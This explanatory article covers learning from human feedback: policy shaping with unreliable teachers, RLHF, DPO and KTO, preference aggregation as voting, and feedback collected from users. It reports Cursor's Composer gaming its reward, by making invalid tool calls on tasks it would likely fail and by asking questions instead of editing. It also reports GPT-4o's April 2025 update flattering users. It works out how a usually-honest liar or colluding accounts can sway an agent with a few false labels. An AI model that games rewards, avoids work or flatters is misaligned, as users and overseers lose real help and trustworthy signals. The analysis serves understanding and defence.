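|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man | 546.9 | 632.0 | 660.8 |
| Taxi | 201.3 | 209.2 | 209.8 |
| Frozen Lake, random map with several routes | 0.0 | 32.9 | 34.8 |
| Frozen Lake, easy | 0.2 | 38.3 | 38.6 |
| Frozen Lake, medium | 0.0 | 31.4 | 35.1 |
| Frozen Lake, hard | 0.0 | 19.1 | 26.4 |
| Blood glucose, child (% of time in range) | 36.7 | 49.5 | 54.4 |
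| Blood glucose, adolescent (% of time in range) | 45.7 | 69.6 | 75.6 |
| Blood glucose, adult (% of time in range) | 60.6 | 80.4 | 88.6 |

On Taxi and the easy Frozen Lake map, choosing which questions to ask gave almost no benefit. Erskine and colleagues think this is because many routes in these games are about equally good. An agent may then be unsure which of two equally good actions is better, and waste questions on them. The choice of questions mattered much more on the hard map, where every successful route passes through narrow gaps, but most of the improvement over an agent without teachers still came from having teachers at all.

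In the glucose task, the agent gave insulin to simulated patients with type 1 diabetes. At each step it chose one of six doses based on the patient's blood glucose, recent meals, remaining insulin and the time of day. It aimed to keep glucose between 70 and 180 milligrams per decilitre. Five simulated teachers, one of them correct only 30% of the time, compared its doses with those of an existing insulin controller.

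US regulators have approved the simulator as a substitute for some preclinical trials, but the experiment was small, with three virtual patients and five training runs for each. The percentages cover the whole training period, so they measure how fast the agent learned rather than how well it treated patients at the end. They also don't isolate the value of estimating the teachers' reliability, because the researchers didn't test a version that trusted all five equally.

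Because the agent decides what to ask, a dishonest teacher can't pick a state and flood it with labels. But the agent asks exactly when its own experience gives no clear answer, so a dishonest teacher it trusts can then decide the matter with a single vote. Erskine and colleagues write that any real use would first need tests against adversarial teachers.

### A liar who is usually honest

A teacher trying to manipulate the agent doesn't need to lie often. Suppose someone gives 95 honest labels in ordinary situations and five false ones in the one state they care about. Even if the agent recognises all five as false, it estimates the teacher's consistency at 0.95, so each of the teacher's net votes multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.05 = 19.

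In the earlier example, honest teachers gave A three net votes at a consistency of 0.8, for a weight of 64. The 95 correct labels now give the five false votes for B a weight of 19⁵, or about 2.5 million, so B wins by almost 39,000 to one. At a consistency of 0.8, the same five votes would have won by only 16 to one. The honest teachers now need 11 net votes for A to outweigh the five false ones, instead of six.

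The formula goes wrong because it assumes a teacher is equally consistent everywhere. Dawid and Skene's model makes a similar assumption. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) points out that the model treats a worker as equally good at all items that share the same true answer. Hosseini and colleagues also give each person a single trust value. This simplification is tolerable for honest errors, but a liar can exploit it by choosing where to lie.

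The damage from the false votes depends on where they fall. If the liar spreads them over five states, each state gets one vote with a weight of 19, and three net votes from honest teachers outweigh it. The game's points also help correct a false label that leads the agent straight to the ghost, because the agent soon learns the penalty. A lie about two moves whose values differ by only a few points can go uncorrected for much longer. If the liar targets a state the agent seldom visits, the agent may never gain enough experience to correct the lie.

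Yamagata and colleagues suggest estimating consistency separately for groups of states, partly to catch a teacher "who becomes unreliable only in certain situations". They haven't tested this, and it would leave less data for each estimate. Dividing a teacher's 100 labels among ten groups would leave only about ten per estimate. The groups would also have to match the situations in which the teacher lies. Five false labels stand out in a group of ten, but not among 50 honest labels about similar situations.

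The developer's own ratings have a related weakness. Steinhardt and colleagues guarantee only that the items they select are good on average, to within a margin the manager chooses. A few bad items among thousands can fall within that margin, and an attacker may only want to get a few selected.

### Teachers who work together

Multiplying the teachers' policies is justified only if the teachers' errors are independent once we know which action is best. If one person controls ten accounts, a false opinion enters the product ten times, as if ten people had reached it separately. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) describes colluding annotators as especially harmful to methods that rely on independence. Methods for detecting these annotators treat them as outliers and try to filter them out.

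Some colluders are easy to notice because they are so active. *Mitigating Observation Biases in Crowdsourced Label Aggregation* (2023) simulated colluders who answered every task and all gave the same randomly chosen label, adding more of them until half of all labels came from harmful workers. It compared a plain majority vote with one that gives a label less weight if its author was very likely to answer that task. The weighted vote was more robust, and its advantage was larger against colluders than against workers who each answered at random. But this correction works against people who answer everything, so colluders who gave only a few labels would keep their full weight.

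*Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) claims that its method could in principle cope with far more adversaries than honest annotators. For 100 annotators and two possible labels, it gives the limit as 96 adversaries. This seems to contradict Steinhardt and colleagues, who show that a dishonest majority can be impossible to recognise. The two results probably differ because their assumptions do. The method looks for annotators who depart from Dawid and Skene's model, while the dishonest raters in Steinhardt and colleagues' example imitate a normal crowd perfectly, making independent errors and sharing a false idea of what is good.

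Contributors who lie only occasionally can also do more damage by working together. Suppose five accounts each give 99 honest labels and one false vote for B in the same state. Each has an estimated consistency of 0.99, so each false vote multiplies the odds by 99, and the five together multiply them by about 9.5 billion, compared with 2.5 million for the single liar who cast five false votes. Each of the five accounts has a better record than that liar, and no two of them need to have labelled the same move anywhere else.

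## How are language models fine-tuned on pooled human feedback?

The standard method for fine-tuning language models on human feedback, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), pools the feedback without tracking who gave it. Developers collect comparisons from many people, train one reward model to predict them, and then train the language model to write responses that earn high scores. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used this method with about 40 contractors to turn its language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, which followed instructions better.

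### Collecting comparisons

The contractors first wrote example answers, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with such answers. Later training was meant to stay fairly close to this model, called the reference model. Contractors then ranked four to nine responses to each of 33,000 prompts from best to worst. Most prompts came from OpenAI's customers, so the contractors often had to guess what someone else had wanted. OpenAI used at most 200 prompts from any one user.

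A ranking of nine responses contains 36 preference pairs, but they all come from one person's judgement of one prompt. When the researchers shuffled the pairs from all rankings together, the reward model overfitted, meaning it fitted its training examples too closely to predict new ones well. They therefore processed each ranking as a unit and averaged over its pairs.

The contractors agreed with each other on 72.6% of comparisons. If every disagreement came from independent mistakes, each contractor would be correct about 84% of the time. But contractors who made no mistakes but had different tastes could also agree at that rate. The next step treats both cases the same way.

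### From choices to scores

The reward model is usually a copy of the language model with a new final layer, which outputs a single number for a prompt and a response. The Bradley–Terry formula, which two statisticians published in 1952, turns the scores of two responses into a probability that a person prefers the first:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big)$$

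Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1.1 gives 75% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Chess ratings similarly predict who will win from the gap between two players' ratings. Hosseini and colleagues' model uses the same formula but multiplies the gap by a trust value it learns for each person. The standard reward model gives everyone a value of 1.

Training minimises the following loss, where $y_w$ is the response that the contributor preferred and $y_l$ the other one:

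$$\mathcal{L} = -\ln \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Suppose a user asks how long to boil an egg. Response A gives times for soft and hard eggs, and response B is only "a few minutes". Early in training, the reward model scores A at 0.2 and B at 0.5, which implies a 43% chance that A is preferred. If a contributor picks A, the loss is −ln 0.43, or about 0.85. The update pushes A's score up and B's score down, with a strength of 1 − 0.43 = 0.57. If the reward model had already given A a 95% chance, the strength would have been only 0.05. If three quarters of contributors prefer A, the updates cancel out on average when A's score is ln 3, or about 1.1, above B's, because the model then predicts that 75% will prefer A.

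The reward model can also score responses that nobody has judged. To test whether it had learned more than the tastes of particular people, Ouyang and colleagues divided their contractors into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted 69.6% of the choices made by the group left out, compared with 72.4% for the groups in the training data. The small drop is encouraging, but OpenAI had selected all these contractors with the same screening test, so the result is weak evidence about people unlike them.

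### High scores, with a penalty for drifting

A reward model is reliable only for responses similar to those it was trained on, and a language model trained on its scores alone can find odd responses that score highly by mistake. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference model and maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

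KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of $\ln(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the responses that the new policy generates. It is zero if the two policies are identical and grows as the new policy generates more responses that the reference model would rarely generate. The constant $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

In the egg example, let A and B be the only possible responses, with scores of 1.1 and 0. The reference model writes A 40% of the time, and $\beta$ is 0.5.

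| Probability of A | Average score | Penalty | Score minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% (reference model) | 0.44 | 0.00 | 0.44 |
| 86% | 0.94 | 0.22 | 0.72 |
| 100% | 1.10 | 0.46 | 0.64 |

Always writing A earns the highest score but pays too large a penalty. The best policy writes A 86% of the time, which follows from a general formula for the optimum:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{Z(x)}$$

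$Z(x)$ is the sum that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The gap of 1.1 multiplies the odds of A by $e^{2.2}$, or about nine, which turns odds of two to three into six to one. With $\beta = 0.1$, the same gap would multiply them by about 60,000.

A real prompt has too many possible responses to calculate $Z(x)$. Ouyang and colleagues approached the optimum with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy. The language model generated responses to 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them, and PPO adjusted the language model. This training worsened the model's results on some standard language tests, so the researchers mixed in ordinary text prediction, which reversed much of the decline.

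Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time. They even preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those from GPT-3 with 175 billion. Contractors who had supplied no training data had similar preferences. Still, Ouyang and colleagues claim only that the method fits a model to the preferences of "a specific group of people", mostly their contractors and researchers.

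### DPO: learning from pairs without a reward model

PPO is costly because the developer has to run several models at once and keep generating new responses. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, avoid this by solving the formula for the optimum for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \ln Z(x)$$

The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels in the gap between two scores, and the Bradley–Terry formula needs only the gap. Putting this expression into the reward model's loss gives the loss for direct preference optimisation (DPO):

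$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\ln \sigma\!\left(\beta \ln \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

The developer can now train the language model directly on the pairs. Each response has an implied score, which is positive if the model being trained is more likely to produce that response than the reference model is.

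In the egg example, both implied scores start at 0, so the formula predicts a 50–50 split. After training moves A's probability from 40% to 86% and B's from 60% to 14%, the implied scores are about 0.38 and −0.72. The gap is again 1.1, which corresponds to the 75% of contributors who prefer A. DPO therefore reaches the same policy as training with the reward model and the penalty, at least with unlimited data and perfect training.

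Rafailov and colleagues found DPO at least as effective as PPO in tests on sentiment, summaries and dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. However, DPO usually learns from a fixed set of pairs, which may not include the kinds of responses the model writes later in training. Earlier research on reward models shows this can matter. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), raters comparing summaries of online posts favoured a model trained with fresh judgements 71% of the time over one trained on a fixed set. The fixed set worked just as well for continuing a text in a certain style.

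### KTO: learning from single thumbs

A thumbs-down on a single response has no partner to form a pair with, so DPO cannot use it directly. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, designed a loss for such labels. The name stands for Kahneman–Tversky optimisation, after the two psychologists whose prospect theory holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point. The loss for one response is

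$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KTO}} = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\big(1 - \sigma(\beta(r - z_0))\big) & \text{for a thumbs-up} \\ \lambda_U\big(1 - \sigma(\beta(z_0 - r))\big) & \text{for a thumbs-down} \end{cases}$$

Here $r = \ln(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x))$ measures how much more likely the response is under the current policy than under the reference model. The reference point $z_0$ is the KL divergence between the two, so it rises as the policy moves away from the reference model. The loss on a response that received a thumbs-up therefore falls most if the model makes that response more likely without changing much else.

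Suppose A has a thumbs-up and B a thumbs-down, with $\beta$ at 0.5 and both $\lambda$ values at 1. Each loss starts at 0.5. When the policy produces A 86% of the time, $r$ is 0.76 for A and −1.43 for B, and $z_0$ is 0.45. The losses have then fallen to 0.46 for A and 0.28 for B.

The two $\lambda$ values control how much each kind of label counts. If there are ten thumbs-downs for every thumbs-up, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend weighting each thumbs-up 10 to 15 times as heavily. This keeps the model from learning mainly what to avoid, but it also gives the few people who press thumbs-up a large influence.

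KTO and DPO differ in how strongly they update the model on a label that conflicts sharply with what it has learned. If the scaled gap inside $\sigma$ is −3, meaning that the model has so far learned the opposite of what the label indicates, the DPO update has 95% of its maximum strength. The KTO update has only about 18%, because the curve flattens out at both ends. This weaker update helps if the label is a mistake and hurts if the label is a correction that the model needs.

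In Ethayarajh and colleagues' experiments, KTO matched or beat DPO on models with 1 billion to 30 billion parameters. On a test of mathematical reasoning, for example, one model scored 53.5 with KTO and 40.0 with DPO. But that result came from synthetic feedback rather than human judgements. Most of the experiments also split preference pairs, counting the preferred response as a thumbs-up and the other as a thumbs-down, although real users might have disliked both.

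In a test closer to real use, the researchers kept only one response per prompt. The KTO model's answers beat the dataset's example answers 63% of the time, compared with 60% for the DPO model's, with margins of error above three points. This shows that single labels can work about as well as pairs, but not that they work better.

### The resemblance to policy shaping

The formula for the penalised optimum looks much like Advise. Writing the power of $C/(1-C)$ as an exponential makes the likeness clearer:

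$$\text{RLHF:}\quad \pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{1}{\beta}\,r(x,y)\right)$$

$$\text{Advise:}\quad \pi(a \mid s) \propto \pi_R(a \mid s)\,\exp\!\left(\ln\frac{C}{1-C}\;\Delta_a\right)$$

| | RLHF | Advise |
|---|---|---|
| Policy without this feedback | Reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ | Agent's own policy, $\pi_R$ |
| What people's judgements become | Learned score, $r$ | Net votes, $\Delta$ |
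| Weight of the judgements | $1/\beta$ | $\ln\frac{C}{1-C}$ |

A consistency of 0.8 gives a weight of ln 4, or about 1.39, which corresponds to a $\beta$ of 0.72. The weight approaches zero as $C$ falls towards 0.5 or as $\beta$ becomes very large, so trusting the teachers less in one formula has the same effect as penalising drift more in the other. But an agent can estimate from the teachers' labels how often they are correct ($C$), whereas a developer chooses $\beta$ by trial and error.

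The two methods also treat the number of votes differently. Suppose six of ten contributors prefer response A, and count each preference for A as a "right" and each preference for B as a "wrong". A then has two net votes, and at $C = 0.8$ Advise multiplies A's weight by 16. If 600 of 1,000 contributors prefer A, it has 200 net votes and the factor is $4^{200}$, a number with 121 digits. The Bradley–Terry gap is ln 1.5 in both cases. Advise treats every label as evidence about a single correct answer, so its confidence in A rises as votes accumulate at the same 60% split. In a reward model, the 60% itself measures how much better A is, and more votes only make that measurement more precise.

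Unlike Advise, a reward model applies what it has learned from one prompt to others, so a developer can use thousands of prompts that each appear only once. Policy shaping can also generalise across states. In *Policy Shaping in Continuous State Spaces*, Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz did this by training a neural network on "right" and "wrong" labels. In simulations, their method did as well as or better than the methods they compared it with, on average.

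The standard language-model methods don't model each teacher's consistency separately. The closest early attempt was in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), where people compared clips of games and simulated robots. The researchers assumed that a person answers at random 10% of the time. Such a person would pick a clearly better clip 95% of the time, so the assumption works like a consistency of 0.95 for everyone, however careful they are.

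An Advise agent's own policy changes as it learns from the game's points, whereas the reference model stays fixed during training. If contributors reward a false statement, the penalty slows the model's shift toward making it, but the formula includes no check on whether the statement is true.

Griffith and colleagues objected to turning feedback into reward, which is what a reward model does. But the praise loop they observed doesn't arise in the same form in language models, because an episode normally ends after one response and the model can't go back to collect the same praise again.

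### Where the method came from

The RLHF formula resembles the one in Advise, but the similarity alone does not show that one method descends from the other. The RLHF formula is the general solution to maximising a reward with a KL penalty, and Rafailov and colleagues take it from earlier work on control and reinforcement learning. Advise multiplies two policies because Bayes' rule combines independent evidence by multiplication.

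Christiano and colleagues write that their algorithm follows the same basic approach as work from 2012 and 2014 by Akrour and colleagues, who had people compare whole runs of an agent's behaviour. Christiano's team switched to short clips and neural networks, and taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips with 900 comparisons, collected in less than an hour. They also found that people had to keep making comparisons during training. When people made comparisons only at the start, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless rallies.

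Their paper cites TAMER and COACH as experiments with real human feedback but calls the algorithms "less similar" to its own. It does not cite Griffith and colleagues.

Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to GPT-2, an earlier OpenAI language model. They credit the idea of having people choose between alternatives to Christiano and colleagues, and the KL penalty to work by Jaques and colleagues on generating music and dialogue. Raters picked the best of four responses, and 5,000 of these choices were enough to make the model's writing more vividly descriptive than the original model's in 86% of comparisons. The paper does not cite Griffith and colleagues either.

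Ouyang and colleagues say they follow earlier work on comparisons by Ziegler and colleagues and a later study on summaries. They do not mention policy shaping in their discussion of related research, though it may have influenced them indirectly.

Surveys from the same period also treated the two approaches as separate. Zhang and colleagues list learning from preferences and learning from right-or-wrong feedback as different types of guidance, and *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021) calls preference learning "quite distinct" from the other methods it covers.

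These ways of learning from preferences are still used, and for a growing range of purposes. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes fitting a reward model with the Bradley–Terry formula as the typical form of RLHF. *MR-Align* (2025) builds on KTO to improve the factual accuracy of reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The labels can now also come from another model that judges the responses, not only from people.

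### What happens when 60% disagree with 40%

In the earlier example of honest disagreement, 60% of contributors preferred short answers and 40% thorough ones. A reward model trained on their comparisons gives short answers a score that is ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41, higher. If the reference model writes each kind half the time, the result depends on $\beta$:

| $\beta$ | Factor for the odds of a short answer | Share of short answers after training |
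|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 69% |
| 0.1 | 57.7 | 98% |

At a $\beta$ of 1, the model happens to reproduce the split. At 0.1, the 40% get the kind of answer they want only 2% of the time, although nobody chose to give their preference so little weight. DPO has the same optimum.

The reference model can also tip the result towards the minority's choice. If it writes short answers only 1% of the time, then at a $\beta$ of 0.1 the trained model still writes them only 37% of the time. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that DPO's best policy may favour the minority's choice if the majority is small enough and the reference model strongly favours that choice.

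KTO, by contrast, keeps pushing the model towards short answers for as long as training continues. Splitting 100 of these comparisons into single labels gives the short answer 60 thumbs-ups and 40 thumbs-downs. With equal $\lambda$ values, opposite labels on the same response cancel, so the update depends on the 20 net thumbs-ups, much as in Advise. A split of 51 to 49 would push the same way, but more weakly. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that favouring the majority like this conflicts with many theories of fairness.

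Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, study the problem more generally. They use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a person's judgement but does not reach the reward model, such as the contributor's identity. They prove that, with enough data and every pair compared equally often, a Bradley–Terry reward model ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average share of wins against the others.

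With only two options, the majority wins under this rule, but a third option can change that. Suppose contributors also see rambling answers, and those who like thorough answers prefer even a rambling answer to a short one.

| Share of contributors | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Short | Thorough | Rambling |
| 40% | Thorough | Rambling | Short |

The short answer wins 60% of its comparisons with each of the others, so its average is 60%. The thorough answer wins 40% of its comparisons with the short one and all of its comparisons with the rambling one, so its average is 70%. The reward model therefore gives the thorough answer the highest score, although 60% of contributors prefer the short one. The short answer would have scored highest if the rambling one had been left out.

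*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* describes one limit of the comparison with voting. An election has a fixed list of candidates, but a language model can write a vast number of responses, and the model changes as developers collect data. The outcome therefore also depends on which responses the developer shows people.

Borda count gives contributors a reason to misreport their preferences. If those who like short answers claimed to prefer rambling answers to thorough ones, the thorough answer's average would fall from 70% to 40%, and the short answer would win. Slightly more than a third of them would be enough to change the result. They would only need to lie about the order of the two answers they like less, and could still rank their favourite first.

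Comparisons also leave out how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from wealthy families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, but a poorer student might not be able to afford college without it. If 80% of users vote against mentioning the grant, the reward model learns to favour answers that omit it, even if the benefit to the other 20% is far greater than the inconvenience to the majority.

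A better training method can't fully fix this. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that comparisons alone don't always contain enough information to recover the average benefit. Asking people how strongly they feel would supply some of the missing information, but the researchers warn that a system following the most extreme preferences could also be dangerous.

They propose that the reward model should at least show where people disagree. Their method, distributional preference learning, predicts a range of scores for each response instead of one number. They tested it on data from Anthropic in which some raters had judged how helpful responses were and others how harmless. The labels didn't show the reward model which standard a rater had used. They then measured how often each reward model scored a harmful answer to a jailbreak prompt above a safe one. For the last row, they scored each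 response near the bottom of its predicted range, at the first percentile.

| Reward model | Preferred the harmful answer | Correct about helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness judgements only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness judgements only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both kinds, single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both kinds, low end of the range | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Scoring at the low end roughly halved the combined model's failures and lowered accuracy on helpfulness by two percentage points. It works here because a harmful but helpful answer scores well on one standard and badly on the other. It would do little for the original 60–40 split, where each answer has a large group that dislikes it, so both would score badly.

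## Where does the feedback come from in practice, and what went wrong without an attacker?

OpenAI trained InstructGPT on feedback from contractors it had selected and paid. Developers now also collect feedback from volunteers and ordinary users of their products. Users are far more numerous and their feedback is cheap to collect, but they judge an answer by their immediate reaction. A model trained on their approval can learn bad habits even if every contributor is sincere.

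### Volunteer projects

The German non-profit LAION started OpenAssistant in 2022 and asked volunteers to create public training data for chatbots, according to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026). *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) reports that more than 13,500 people took part. The published dataset has 161,443 messages in 35 languages and 461,292 quality ratings. Apart from 8,576 machine-written messages, volunteers wrote both the user's requests and the assistant's replies, and they ranked one another's replies. A volunteer could therefore influence the prompt, the response and the label, which is more control than a hired rater or a chatbot user usually has.

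The website automatically removed a message if several volunteers marked it as spam. Moderators reviewed messages that volunteers had flagged for problems such as hate speech or personal information. Volunteers earned points for their work, but many of the points for a reply depended on how others later ranked it. A "Trollboard" ranked contributors by the complaints and down-votes their messages received, so that a few moderators could find the worst offenders among thousands of users. Someone who wrote good replies but ranked other people's replies dishonestly would hardly have shown up there.

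The project merged several rankings of the same replies using a variant of Tideman's method, a voting rule based on which reply wins each head-to-head comparison. Its result can differ from that of the Borda count, which a reward model implicitly follows. In the earlier example with short, thorough and rambling answers, Tideman's method would put the short answer first because a majority preferred it to each of the others, whereas the thorough one came first under the Borda count.

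The volunteers were not representative, and no voting rule could fix that. A small number of very active people supplied a significant part of the data, much as User M did for Cobot, and the 270 volunteers who answered a survey were mostly male.

*The ShareLM Collection and Plugin* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2024) describes a way to collect conversations that people are having anyway. A browser extension records a volunteer's chats with various chatbots and lets the volunteer rate them with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Each chat stays on the volunteer's computer for 24 hours so the volunteer can delete it. A program then removes names, addresses and phone numbers, and the researchers check the data by hand before each public release. The collection holds more than 2.3 million conversations with over 40 models, but most come from existing public datasets, and the extension had few users.

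The extension gives each user a random ID and doesn't require registration. This protects privacy, but a person who reinstalls the extension would presumably appear as a new contributor, which makes it hard to estimate anyone's reliability over time.

Open projects also depend on access to companies' products. An earlier extension, ShareGPT, collected over 400,000 conversations with ChatGPT, and 90,000 of them became a public dataset before the service shut down. Companies collect conversations through their own products and use them internally. Don-Yehiya and colleagues therefore call open collection tools a high priority, citing *The Future of Open Human Feedback*, a 2024 paper they wrote with a larger group.

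### What companies collect

Since the autumn of 2025, Anthropic has been able to use chats and coding sessions from its consumer products to improve its Claude models, with the user's permission. It then keeps the data for five years instead of the usual 30 days. It also keeps feedback on Claude's responses for five years, and excludes conversations the user deletes from future training.

GitHub, whose Copilot assistant suggests code, instead trains on users' data unless they opt out. GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) set April 24, 2026, as the starting date. GitHub may collect data such as prompts, thumbs ratings, and the suggestions a programmer accepted or modified. Business customers are exempt. The Decoder's *GitHub will use Copilot interaction data to train AI models* quotes GitHub's chief product officer as saying that acceptance rates had already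 risen in tests with data from Microsoft employees.

Acceptance alone is a weak measure, since a programmer can accept a suggestion and delete it a minute later. GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports that a new custom model had a 12% higher acceptance rate and that programmers accepted and kept 20% more characters.

The editor Cursor feeds users' reactions back into its models much faster. Its Tab model handles over 400 million requests a day, and Jackson and colleagues need only 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect the data for the next training step. They work quickly because their training method estimates how to improve a policy from that policy's own actions, so reactions to an older version give less accurate estimates.

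In 2026, Cursor extended this approach to Composer, a model that carries out larger programming tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a cycle of about five hours in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. The company turns users' reactions into rewards, updates the model, runs automatic tests and releases the new version if the results are good. In comparisons between versions, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and the share of Composer's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%. A five-hour cycle is too short for experts to spend days trying out each version.

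### Complaints and corrections in the conversation

A user who types "no, I meant the other file" has given feedback without pressing any button. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, looked for such remarks in a public collection of one million chats. One of the researchers read the first 300 conversations and kept 223 after removing offensive and non-English ones. Of these, 77 contained feedback, with 101 cases in all:

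| Type of feedback | Cases |
|---|---|
| Repeating or rephrasing the request | 37 |
| Asking for clarification | 24 |
| Pointing out a mistake and correcting it | 18 |
| Pointing out a mistake without correcting it | 13 |
| Praise or thanks | 9 |

Users complain more than they praise, probably because complaining can get them a better answer. Feedback was less than half as common in a comparable set of chats from 2019, even though the chatbot made many mistakes. The researchers suspect that people now expect more and talk to chatbots more naturally.

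The researchers could not read a million chats by hand, so they instructed a language model to find the feedback. On the hand-labelled conversations, it marked 134 passages, of which 58 matched the researcher's labels. It missed 43 of the 101 cases the researcher had labelled, and more than half of what it marked was wrong by this standard, although many of the errors were debatable. From the full collection, it extracted 173,859 examples. If the error rate was the same, only about 75,000 would match a human reader's judgement.

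The researchers then fine-tuned three models on 8,448 responses that users had praised. A human judge compared 100 pairs of answers per model and preferred the fine-tuned version in 69% to 81.5% of cases. The comparison was easy to win, because the original models had not been trained for conversation, and ordinary chat data without any feedback might have improved them too. For the two smaller models, one automatic judge preferred the versions that had not been fine-tuned.

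### What users notice and models miss

*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* described user feedback as noisy and hard to learn from. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that the problem is partly how researchers measure its benefits.

They took a strong model's answers to 500 difficult questions and had another model produce 2,000 faulty versions, each with one planted error. The error swapped cause and effect, removed a crucial detail, replaced a name or reversed a logical condition. One error, for example, turned a command that deletes inactive accounts into one that deletes all accounts. A large model and a small one then tried to improve the faulty answers, either with no feedback or with a simulated user's comment. The table shows how often the models fixed the planted error (the two middle rows come from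 a smaller sample).

| Feedback | Large model | Small model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| Only that something is wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What is wrong | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

(For the small model, the text of the paper gives somewhat lower figures, 42.7% without feedback and 77.9% with instructions for the fix.) Even feedback stating only that something was wrong, about as much as a thumbs-down conveys, made a difference.

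The researchers also tested 1,000 pieces of feedback from real chats. They first removed remarks that reflected only one person's wishes, such as a follow-up saying that a pasta recipe should be vegan. Slightly less than half of the feedback remained. With it, the large model resolved the user's complaint in 89% of cases, compared with 70% without it. The small model improved from 26% to 53%.

These real-chat figures are much less certain than those for planted errors. An automatic judge decided whether a revision had resolved the complaint, and it agreed poorly with a human reader (0.24 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.81 for the planted errors). The judge also checked whether the revision did what the user wanted, so a model that obeyed a false correction would have counted as a success.

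The researchers also had a stronger model judge which of two revisions was better, one made with feedback and one made without. When only the revision made with feedback had fixed the problem, the judge chose it in just 54.6% of cases with planted errors and 34% of cases from real chats, for revisions written by the large model. In the remaining cases, it chose the unfixed answer or rated the two as tied. The revisions made without feedback contained more changes of style, which may have influenced its choices.

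The researchers' explanation is that a model that can't find an error when revising an answer also tends to miss it when judging one. To test this, they had the large model judge the small model's revisions. It chose correctly in 87.7% of cases where it could have fixed the error itself, and in 72.2% of cases where it had needed feedback. It was still right most of the time in the harder cases, so "can not detect" in the paper's title is too strong. The study used the feedback only to revise answers, not to train any model. But if the result carries over to training, a developer who uses a model to screen users' corrections may discard some of the most valuable ones.

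### Reward hacking at Cursor

Training can also go wrong after the feedback arrives, when software turns it into rewards. Jackson and colleagues report two cases in which Composer learned to exploit this step, a problem known as reward hacking.

Composer works by issuing commands called tool calls, for example to read a file. Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid tool call. Suppose a success earns 1 point, a failure loses 1 point and a discarded example counts as 0. If Composer has a probability $p$ of completing a task, trying it earns $p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$ points on average, which is negative when $p$ is below one half. An invalid call then scores better than trying, and Composer did learn to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor stopped this by counting invalid calls as failures.

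In the other case, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it could lose points only for code it had written. The number of edits dropped steeply until the company noticed and changed the reward.

Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are easier to catch with real users, who want to get their work done and will complain if a model cheats. They reason that if the reward captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model. That condition is doubtful, because although programmers soon discover that an edit is missing, someone who asks for personal advice may be happy with a bad answer for a long time.

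### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI ran into this problem with the update described at the start. According to OpenAI, the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company completed the release on a Friday, and by Sunday it could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before every conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

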